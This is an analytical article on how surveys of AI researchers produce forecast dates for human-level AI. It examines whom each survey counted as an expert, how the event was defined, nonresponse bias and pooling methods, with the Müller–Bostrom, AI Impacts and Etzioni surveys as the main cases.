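# Who counts as an expert in surveys on when human-level AI will arrive

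## How surveys of researchers produce a date for human-level AI

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are a common source of predicted dates for human-level AI. The organisers ask dozens to thousands of people when machines will be able to do what humans do, combine the answers, and publish the year by which the group thinks there is a 50% chance that this will have happened. The practice goes back at least to 1972. Critics object that a claim such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2040" depends on whom the organisers counted as experts, and that the organisers asked the wrong people or the wrong mix of people.

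*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) omits important details of a survey it cites. It takes the result from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reports that the median expert expected "human-level AI" between about 2040 and 2050. Bostrom had run the survey in 2012 and 2013 with Vincent Müller, another philosopher at Oxford. As Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median respondent gave even odds that a machine able to do most human professions would exist around 2040 to 2050. The later account leaves out the even odds and the fact that 115 of the 170 responses came from participants of conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. It also adds the notion of "human-level" AI, which Müller and Bostrom had deliberately kept out of their definition.

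Some press reports preserve more of a survey's details. VentureBeat kept the 50% chance in its headline on a 2023 survey, and its opening paragraphs gave the number of people polled, where they had published, and the condition that science continues without disruption.

Surveys of researchers all produce a date for human-level AI through the same steps. The people running the survey define an event, choose whom to invite, pool the answers of those who reply into one forecast, and report the year in which that forecast reaches a 50% probability. Errors can enter at every step, and a reader who sees only the year can't tell which step affected it.

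### The event

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term they coined for their survey and defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They wanted a definition based on behaviour, and they avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because those would have associated the questionnaire with particular camps. They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. These could differ a good deal, since a few occupations employ a large share of workers.

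AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016. Its surveys use the same acronym, HLMI, for a different event. As defined in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

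A machine that did most jobs as well as an average employee, but cost ten times the wage, would meet the 2012–13 definition and fail the later one. So would a cheap machine that could do everything except surgery. Anything that met the later definition would almost certainly meet the earlier one. A consistent person should therefore give the later definition the same year or a later year, so the reported date can become later between two surveys even if nobody has changed their mind.

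*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, compares Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 result with the 2016 and 2023 author surveys and finds "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". In the review's own figures, however, the estimate moved later between 2012–13 and 2016. Two likely reasons are that the 2016 survey asked about a harder event and had different respondents, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

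The author surveys also include a second question, about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that holds for all occupations. Before this question, respondents estimate when four jobs will be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Respondents date HLMI and FAOL decades apart, even though the two look like nearly the same event. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

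Another group, Zhang and colleagues, ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

Before 2012, surveys had no common event for researchers to predict. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked in 1972 about computing with "intelligence at adult human level". At AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, participants voted on when machines would simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. They chose among brackets such as "between 26 and 50 years" and "never", so the vote yields no exact year. Participants in a poll at the AGI-09 conference in 2009 estimated when AI would pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's), when it would pass a school exam meant for nine-year-olds, and when it would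 do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

### From a list of names to a set of answers

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey's organisers select the people they invite. It stands in for the population whose views they want. In surveys about human-level AI, that population is vague because there is no register of people who know when machines will match humans, so the choice of list largely determines who counts as an expert.

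Surveys have mostly drawn their experts from either the participants of a conference (an attendee survey) or everyone who published at chosen conferences or in chosen journals within some period (an author survey). For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts chose people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. For 2023 it added a third, ICLR, along with two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR.

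An invitation list can have poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out people whose opinion matters, and more replies from those on it will not fix this. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 author survey think that researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues the survey draws on. A list can also include people who do not belong on it. The organisers sent the survey to 19,874 e-mail addresses and received 2,052 replies, and 1,580 respondents remained after they removed those they had invited by mistake.

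The invitation can also affect which opinions are represented among respondents. Müller and Bostrom told invitees that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which was likely to attract some researchers and annoy others. AI Impacts has tried to reveal less in its invitations. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers wrote to each author individually, announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50.

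Most researchers invited to take part in a survey do not answer. The response rate is the share who do, and nonresponse bias is the error that arises when their views differ from those of the people who don't. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, half of whom expect HLMI soon and half of whom expect it late. If 30% of the "soon" half and 10% of the "late" half reply, the organisers receive 150 "soon" answers and 50 "late" ones, and an evenly split field appears to lean three to one towards "soon". The response rate is 20%, but it would also be 20% if both halves had replied at that rate, and then there would be no bias. A low response rate therefore makes nonresponse bias possible but does not show how large it is.

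Organisers ask respondents to put numbers on their hunches in two ways. In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents see probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and give a year for each. Müller and Bostrom used this form, with a menu of years from 2012 to 5000 and a box for "never". In a fixed-years question, respondents see dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that the event will have happened by each one. The surveys of authors randomly assign half the respondents to each form, because the choice of form affects the answers.

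Each date is based on answers from only some of the survey's respondents. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random part of the sample to keep the questionnaire short. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Random assignment should not bias either date.

### From a set of answers to one year

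The simplest way to pool forecasts (combine many into one) is to take the median, which is the middle answer when all of them are listed in order. If five respondents answer 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2500, the median is 2050, while the mean is 2139 because of the one very late answer.

Answers about HLMI are skewed towards late dates because respondents can name a year centuries away but not one in the past. Müller and Bostrom therefore led with the medians of the years by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving, and reported the means, which were later, beside them. They left "never" answers out of both. Seven people answered "never" to the 50% question, about 4% of the responses. Counting those answers as later than any year would have moved the median three or four places later in the ranking. For the 90% question, 28 people answered "never", so the omission matters more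 there.

The author surveys pool whole forecasts instead of single years. Each respondent has supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a curve from the gamma family to those three points. The curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, and it gives that person's probability, $F_i(t)$, that HLMI will exist by year $t$. They then average the curves of all $n$ respondents:

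$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The published 50% year is the $t$ at which $F(t)=0.5$.

The year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50% can differ from the median of the individual 50% years. Suppose three respondents give HLMI by 2050 a probability of 90%, 40% and 40%. The average is about 57%, so the pooled forecast reaches 50% before 2050, although two of the three respondents put their own 50% year after it. The fitted gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come. Both methods count each person once, so a group that replies in larger numbers carries more weight, whether or not anyone intended it to.

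Reporting only the 50% year leaves out most of what respondents supplied, including their 10% and 90% years and the spread of opinion. Reports often also omit the HLMI question's condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A narrow band around the published curve can also mislead. Grace and colleagues point out that their band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because respondents agreed more. The band shows how much the average might change if chance had picked other respondents from the same pool. It doesn't account for bias from leaving people out of the pool or from people choosing not to answer.

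### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom collected the details of the polls that preceded theirs. Counts for the AI Impacts surveys come from the project's summary page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and from Grace and colleagues, who also give the 2019 figures. The second 2016 entry is the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), established researchers whom the association has honoured with that title.

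| Year | Group polled | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence (Michie) | 67 | – |
| 2006 | Participants of AI@50 | 123 votes | – |
| 2009 | Participants of AGI-09 | 21 | unknown |
| 2011 | Participants of the Winter Intelligence Conference, Oxford | 35 | 41% |
| 2012–13 | Conference participants, members of the Greek AI association, 100 most-cited AI authors (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | 31% |
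| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | somewhat above 15% |
| 2016 | AAAI Fellows (Etzioni) | – | – |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

The AI@50 figure is the number of votes on a single question, and two other questions that day drew 89 and 110. Müller and Bostrom's 170 is a count of responses rather than people, because anyone who belonged to two of their four groups received one questionnaire but was counted in both. The 10% for 2024 is based on the 2,052 replies before the organisers removed anyone.

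Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts almost quadrupled its number of respondents by adding four venues, while the response rate fell from 17% to 15%. The larger sample reduced random sampling error in the pooled year, but the views of the 85% who didn't respond remained unknown.

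## Who was in the surveys of conference attendees

Before surveys of paper authors began in 2016, people trying to predict when human-level AI would arrive often polled whoever was at a conference. One audience mixed senior academics with students, another consisted of people trying to build general AI, and a third was made up of philosophers, engineers and others who met in Oxford to discuss the future of intelligence. These groups gave very different dates, but they were also answering different questions, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much the choice of audience mattered.

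### Dartmouth, 2006

AI@50 marked fifty years since the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave the field its name. More than 100 researchers and scholars came, according to Dartmouth College's *Artificial Intelligence Coined at Dartmouth*. The printed programme (Dartmouth College, 2006) lists 32 speakers, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and three others who had attended the 1956 workshop, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Eight more people presented submitted papers, some with titles far removed from engineering, such as "Survival as a Digital Ghost". One of the eight was Vincent Müller, who later ran the 2012–13 poll with Bostrom. The organisers also used money from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, to invite 25 young postdocs.

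The audience used wireless handsets to answer 39 multiple-choice questions over three days, according to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. On the first day, voters chose the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "more than 50 years", 50 (41%) for "never", and 23 (19%) for a date within 50 years. The median vote was for a date after 2056.

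It is less clear who cast those votes than who gave the talks. If each person voted once, the speakers and the presenters of submitted papers can account for only about a third of the 123 votes. In the magazine article *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) described the voters as a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers", most of whom did not work on general AI. But AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a guess by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many of them were probably college students. Müller and Bostrom mention a group of DARPA-funded graduate students, but the printed programme lists postdocs instead. If 25 of these students or postdocs voted, they would make up a fifth of the vote, and the published totals don't separate their answers from those of senior researchers such as Minsky.

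### The AGI conferences, 2009 and 2011

AGI-09, held in Washington DC in March 2009, was a conference for researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range of a human mind rather than a tool for one task. In *How long until human-level AI?*, the full account of their poll, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) wrote that within AI research, the goal of human-level AI "occupies only a fraction of the field's efforts".

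Twenty-one participants filled in the questionnaire, on paper and not anonymously. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Eight did or led research at companies and independent organisations, and the other two were an administrator at a non-profit organisation and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. Goertzel and colleagues described the group to magazine readers as "leading specialists", which is an exaggeration because the sample had more PhD students than faculty members.

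For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and a range around it. The median best guesses were 2030 for passing a school exam meant for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The organisers treated these as the years by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that when some respondents asked which kind of Turing test to assume, the organisers told them to imagine an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass the shorter test. One respondent seems to have taken "best guess" to mean something other than a 50% chance, and with only 21 respondents, one such misreading can shift a median.

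All 21 respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results agreed "in broad terms" with the vote at Dartmouth, because in both cases significant numbers of informed people expected AGI around the middle of the century. At Dartmouth, 23 of the 123 votes were for that period, so the comparison holds only if 23 counts as a significant number.

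James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled the same conference series again at AGI-11, by e-mail after the event. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations. Respondents could define AGI however they liked. Nearly half expected it before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100, so only a little more than a tenth chose "after 2100" or "never". At Dartmouth, 41% had chosen "never".

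### Oxford, 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 participants at the Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011 and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Bostrom worked, hosted the four-day conference.

This was the most mixed audience of the early polls. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from fields including neuroscience, literature and business. Most had thought about the subject before, and their prior involvement averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale, close to the level called "minor research focus". The topics listed in the programme published by the Future of Humanity Institute may have drawn them. The conference opened with a symposium on the unity of consciousness. The talks on the day of the poll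 covered computer vision and neuroscience, but Bostrom also spoke on how to control a superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI", the problem of building AI that is safe for people. The next day's workshop was about Bostrom's book manuscript.

The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. For the year with a 50% chance, the middle half of answers ranged from 2040 to 2080. Two people implied it would never happen, and three others put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%.

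Sandberg and Bostrom also compared philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else. They found no significant differences in who respondents thought would build such a machine, how it would turn out, or how likely IBM's Watson computer was to win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. They don't list a comparison of the dates each group predicted. With six or eight people in a group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

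They asked readers to take all of the results "with a large grain of salt", because the respondents had selected themselves and some had come in visiting groups whose members presumably thought alike. If six colleagues from one lab share an outlook, their six forms add little more information than one or two would, so the 35 respondents may represent far fewer independent opinions.

### How much was the audience and how much the question

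| Poll | Answers | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 votes | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Middle vote after 2056; 41% "never" |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | School exam; Turing test; Nobel-quality research | 50% years 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | Machine can do virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 50% year 2050 |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 | AGI, as each respondent defines it | Nearly half before 2030 |

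Two other votes at Dartmouth on the same day are a reason to be careful about reading the table as sceptical academics against enthusiasts. The audience voted on when people would understand the basic mental steps of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and on when they would understand the brain's architecture well enough to do so. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of the votes on mental steps (44 of 89) and a slightly smaller share on architecture (51 of 110) went to a date within 50 years, compared with 19% for simulating every aspect of intelligence. "Never" got 41% of the votes on simulating intelligence, 21% on mental steps and 14% on architecture. The audience was much the same each time, though not everyone voted on everything.

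Understanding how to build something comes before building it, so one would expect somewhat earlier dates. That doesn't obviously explain why so many fewer people said "never". Muehlhauser suggests, as AI Impacts also reports, that voters may have taken "every aspect" of human intelligence to include consciousness. Someone who thought machines would one day do every job but never feel anything could then honestly have voted "never". That person might also, without contradiction, have given the AGI-09 organisers a date for the Nobel Prize milestone.

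Another difference in wording has the opposite effect, making the Dartmouth voters look even more sceptical. They chose the *earliest* date, while the later polls collected 50% years. Taken literally, an earliest date is closer to a 10% year, and the median 10% years were 2020 at AGI-09 and 2028 at Winter Intelligence. The median Dartmouth vote, which was later than 2056, is further from those dates than from the median 50% years of 2045 and 2050.

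The gap between the 2009 and 2011 polls needs less explaining. Müller and Bostrom say that the two groups of respondents overlapped significantly and that the 2011 group was "a bit more guarded". But the 2011 definition includes scientific creativity and social skills, which makes it much more like the Nobel Prize milestone than the school exam. The 50% year was 2045 for the Nobel Prize milestone and 2050 for the 2011 definition, a very small difference given that the middle half of the 2011 answers spans forty years.

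So wording could explain much of the difference between Dartmouth and the later conferences, but probably not all of it. Even in the vote with the fewest "never" answers, 14% of the Dartmouth audience chose "never" and another 40% chose "more than 50 years". In Oxford, two people in 35 thought human-level machine intelligence was impossible. To separate the effect of wording from that of audience, an organiser would have to ask different audiences the same question.

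### The four groups of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups. They wrote that earlier polls had "asked specific groups and small samples" and that some had methodological problems. They also wanted to see whether opinions were changing, so they kept their questions close to those of the earlier polls.

| Group | Who was on the list | When they were asked | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
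|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants of "Philosophy and Theory of AI", Thessaloniki, October 2011 | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants of AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, Oxford, December 2012 | About ten days after the meeting | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |

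Only the first two groups are attendee samples. For the TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took a ranking by citations from Microsoft Academic Search, removed people who had died, added names to bring it back to 100, and looked for e-mail addresses on the web. Everyone got a personal link and up to two reminders, except the Greek association's members. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get those members' individual addresses, so they wrote to the mailing list and didn't know which members had replied.

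The PT-AI participants heard about the poll from the organisers more than a year after their conference, while the AGI participants heard about it at the meeting itself. About 15 of the 88 PT-AI participants had attended the conference for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and a number of the non-respondents came from that workshop. Both groups knew the organisers, which probably raised their response rates.

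Müller and Bostrom say the groups have different "theoretical-ideological backgrounds". By their account, most PT-AI participants are interested in theory, do no technical work, and often doubt claims that progress in AI will be easy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field who had published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, was a keynote speaker in 2011. AGI participants are committed to the view that AI research should return from technical details to general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors also mostly do technical work, and are senior, older than the average academic, and often based in the United States.

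A short version of Müller and Bostrom's paper came out in 2014, and the full chapter followed in 2016. In August 2025 a copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv, where it is easy to mistake for a new survey. The text is the same, and the first lines of the copy cite the 2016 chapter. The respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, years before the language models that a reader in 2025 would naturally assume they had in mind. AI Impacts' summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, differs from the paper on two figures. It gives PT-AI a response rate of 43%, but 43 is the number of replies, and it gives the most-cited authors a median 50% year of 2040, while the paper gives 2050.

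### Whether the usual labels fit

Critics and some defenders of the poll divide its respondents into theorists and technical people. The division comes from the paper, where Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups and EETN and TOP100 the "technical" ones. Yet a few pages earlier they say that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work, so by their own description only PT-AI is a theoretical group.

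They use the labels for one result, the expected impact of HLMI on humanity, and the groups do split that way on this question. PT-AI and AGI respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 35% and 36% on average, against 19% for the Greek researchers and 21% for the most-cited authors. The other questions don't show the same split. The median AGI respondent thought there was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI. The medians for the other three groups were between 50% and 60%, so PT-AI was much closer to the two "technical" groups than to AGI. The years by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving follow a similar pattern, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a later survey report, also notes that the AGI respondents had the shortest timelines.

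Respondents could tick any approaches they thought might contribute most to HLMI. Of the AGI respondents, 46% ticked whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software, while none of the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on the other approaches. The AGI participants therefore probably differed from the most-cited authors in their research programme and the expectations that came with it, rather than in their level of technical training.

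Only 20 of the poll's 170 responses came from philosophers, although a related complaint is that it asked them at all. Another 107 came from people whose main discipline was computer science, 14 from psychology and cognitive science, and 10 from mathematics and physics. Even if all 20 philosophers had come from PT-AI, they would have been less than half of that group's 43 replies. This fits the list of speakers in Thessaloniki, which AI Impacts describes as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others.

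### Self-rated expertise and the people who refused

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise from 0 ("none") to 9 ("expert"). The average was 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the questions they had just answered about AI's future. The paper doesn't break these averages down by group, so we can't compare AGI participants with the most-cited authors. Even if AGI participants rated themselves higher on the future of AI, that could mean either that they were overconfident or that the most-cited authors were uninformed, because self-ratings measure confidence at least as much as knowledge.

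The organisers worried about who was missing. Someone who thinks HLMI is unlikely, or a muddled idea, has less reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive. Dreyfus was one such person. He told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and allowed them to publish the remark.

To find out what such people would have answered, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal e-mail. They left out the AGI group because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction", and the Greek association because they couldn't tell who had not replied. Three of the 28 gave in. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI much earlier than their colleagues, with 50% years averaging about 2025. The one PT-AI participant expected it later than the group's median but earlier than its mean.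 (The published differences put that person's 50% year at 2083 if one starts from the group's mean and at 2103 if one starts from its median, so at least one of the numbers in the paper seems to be off.)

Müller and Bostrom said that three people were too few for a confident judgment, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. That is accurate but not very reassuring, because the worry was about people who object to the whole exercise. Twenty-five of the 28 still did not respond under personal pressure, and any such sceptics were probably among them.

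### Whether attendance is a test of expertise

Conferences don't test what their attendees know. In the survey at AGI-09, a patent attorney's predicted dates for human-level AI counted as much as a professor's. Attendees are interested enough in the subject to travel for it, but critics object that this doesn't make them knowledgeable.

The more serious problem is that people with this interest tend to expect general AI sooner. Those who expect it within their careers have more reason to attend a conference about building it than those who think it is centuries away or impossible. A poll of attendees therefore measures, to some extent, the belief that led them to attend. AI Impacts accepts that the AGI-09 participants were experts in their field but still thinks they were "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

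*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) applies the objection to the 2012–13 poll, counting only 29 of the 170 respondents, the most-cited authors, as leading experts in AI. The largest group was the 72 AGI participants, who were also the most willing to respond. The paper conjectures that experts in AI and robotics who don't focus on AGI would be more cautious. The count of 29 is a little strict, since it excludes the 26 Greek respondents, who were all published AI researchers. Even counting them, only about a third of the respondents came from outside the two conference groups.

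The early polls also drew on a small circle of people. Ben Goertzel helped run both AGI polls. Bostrom helped run the 2011 poll, which included some people who had attended AGI-09, and then hosted AGI-12 with Müller. Sandberg and Bostrom found their results "compatible with other survey attempts", referring to the AGI-09 poll and a 2007 online poll that they described as dominated by AI optimists. This agreement is weak confirmation, because it may partly reflect the shared views of a single community.

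Surveying conference attendees is defensible, though. Around 2010 most AI researchers worked on specific problems and had no professional reason to think about when machines would match humans. An authority on speech recognition might have been considering the question briefly and for the first time. Goertzel and colleagues defended their choice on these grounds, calling the AGI-09 participants "the experts most involved in working toward" human-level AI. If familiarity with the question matters, an organiser who avoids enthusiasts may end up with people who know more about AI in general but have thought less about when human-level AI will arrive.

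Attendee samples don't always lean towards early dates, though critics tend to assume they do. The PT-AI sample came from a conference with a prominent sceptic among its keynote speakers, and its 50% year was close to that of the most-cited authors. The Dartmouth audience gave later answers than any of the others. The direction of the bias depends on the conference, so readers can't correct for it by adding a decade to every date from an attendee survey.

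## Other ways of choosing experts

Since 2016, organisers who don't poll conference attendees have mostly chosen people for their standing in the field (AAAI Fellows, for example), for a paper at one of the main machine-learning venues, or for a place on a conference programme. People can't put themselves on these lists, as they can by buying a ticket to a conference. But the committees and reviewers who selected them were judging research and had no reason to consider whether they could predict when machines would match humans.

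### Eminence

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, challenged the evidence on timing in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which relied on surveys such as the 2012–13 poll. He thought Bostrom's respondents did not represent the leading people in the field. His article in *MIT Technology Review* was billed in its subtitle as giving the views of "the people who should really know".

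Etzioni surveyed AAAI Fellows, who have usually made significant contributions for at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI sent his anonymous survey to 193 Fellows in March 2016, and 80 of them (41%) replied. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, which the survey defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

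| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had answered Etzioni's question, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and had inferred that anyone who ticked a later date saw no threat. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" and did see a threat. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

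They also rejected the idea that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. His poll had included the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Etzioni hadn't asked his Fellows about threats at all. (Only 29 of the most-cited researchers replied to Bostrom, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.)

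Dafoe and Russell argued that the two surveys were "entirely consistent" on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI at least 25 years away, so most people should be expected to put superintelligence, a higher bar, more than 25 years away too. Bostrom had written that the medians in his poll gave too little weight to late dates.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that claims about risk should rest on data and that his article had provided unique data. In reply to the argument that his data matched Bostrom's, he said only that the two sides differed on many details.

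The argument is right about the dates. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is 2041. The median respondent in 2012–13 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and most groups put the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years after that at little more than 50%. Someone with those views would expect superintelligence well into the second half of the century and would tick "more than 25 years", as two-thirds of the Fellows did.

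The "never" answers fit much less well. A quarter of the Fellows ticked "never", compared with only 7 of 170 respondents (4.1%) in the poll by Müller and Bostrom when asked for the year of a 50% chance. The 50% question is the natural comparison because a person who gives the event a 40% chance of ever happening would probably tick "never" on Etzioni's form, and would have had to tick it for that question too. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. The most-cited researchers would have matched the Fellows only if all seven "never" answers had come from those 29 people.

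The gap is smaller on the 90% question, where 28 of the 170 respondents (16%) ticked "never". With samples this small, chance could explain the difference between 16% and Etzioni's 25%. But someone who ticked "never" on that question may still think HLMI more likely than not, and would have little reason to tell Etzioni that it will never come.

The surveys were also about different events. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses the best human minds as its standard, including in scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. HLMI in the 2012–13 survey only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. Someone could expect HLMI by 2045 and still believe that no machine will ever be wiser than the wisest human. The Fellows may have been more sceptical than Bostrom's respondents, or they may have been answering a harder question, and we can't tell which from the two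 surveys. Calling the two surveys "entirely consistent" goes too far, but Etzioni's results don't refute the earlier poll.

Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would have overstated the result in the other direction, because the form didn't ask for probabilities. A Fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely and one who thought it certain would both have ticked "more than 25 years". For the same reason, the answers can't be used to calculate the year by which the Fellows thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving. The median answer is some time after 2041, with no upper limit.

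Choosing experts by eminence excludes almost everyone early in their career, however much they know about the newest methods. Choosing by citation count has a similar effect, because older work has had more time to collect citations. Choosing by eminence also assumes that people who did important research are good at judging where research will go next. Dafoe and Russell give a counterexample. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote can't show how often eminent people are wrong, and people retell this one because it is so striking, but it does show that a leading expert on how something works can misjudge what others will do with it.

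### Authorship

AI Impacts, the project behind the author surveys, tries to avoid judging anyone's standing. In 2023 it wrote to every recent author at its chosen venues whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. It defends this as more transparent than deciding who is an expert or letting a survey spread between acquaintances. The organisers have little room to favour people whose opinions they like, and another team could rebuild nearly the same list.

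Researchers who survey published authors still have to choose which venues to draw them from. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first such survey, which drew on two conferences, and the surveys since 2023 have drawn on six venues. Of these six, researchers widely regard NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the best machine learning conferences and JMLR as the field's top journal, while AI Impacts says AAAI and IJCAI are often considered "tier 1.5".

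The table gives the 50% years for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL). The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Survey | Venues | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures are less reliable than the others because they come from a press report. On its summary page, AI Impacts gives no year and says only that the 1,580 researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Portfolio also gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2060, so its dates may be off by a year. The organisers collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, when the opinions were already nearly two years old.

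In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited authors from the same two conferences and asked almost identical questions. Between those surveys the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a change in the rule for choosing experts did not cause either shift. The HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when the organisers also tripled the number of venues. The wider list probably did not cause this change, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two.

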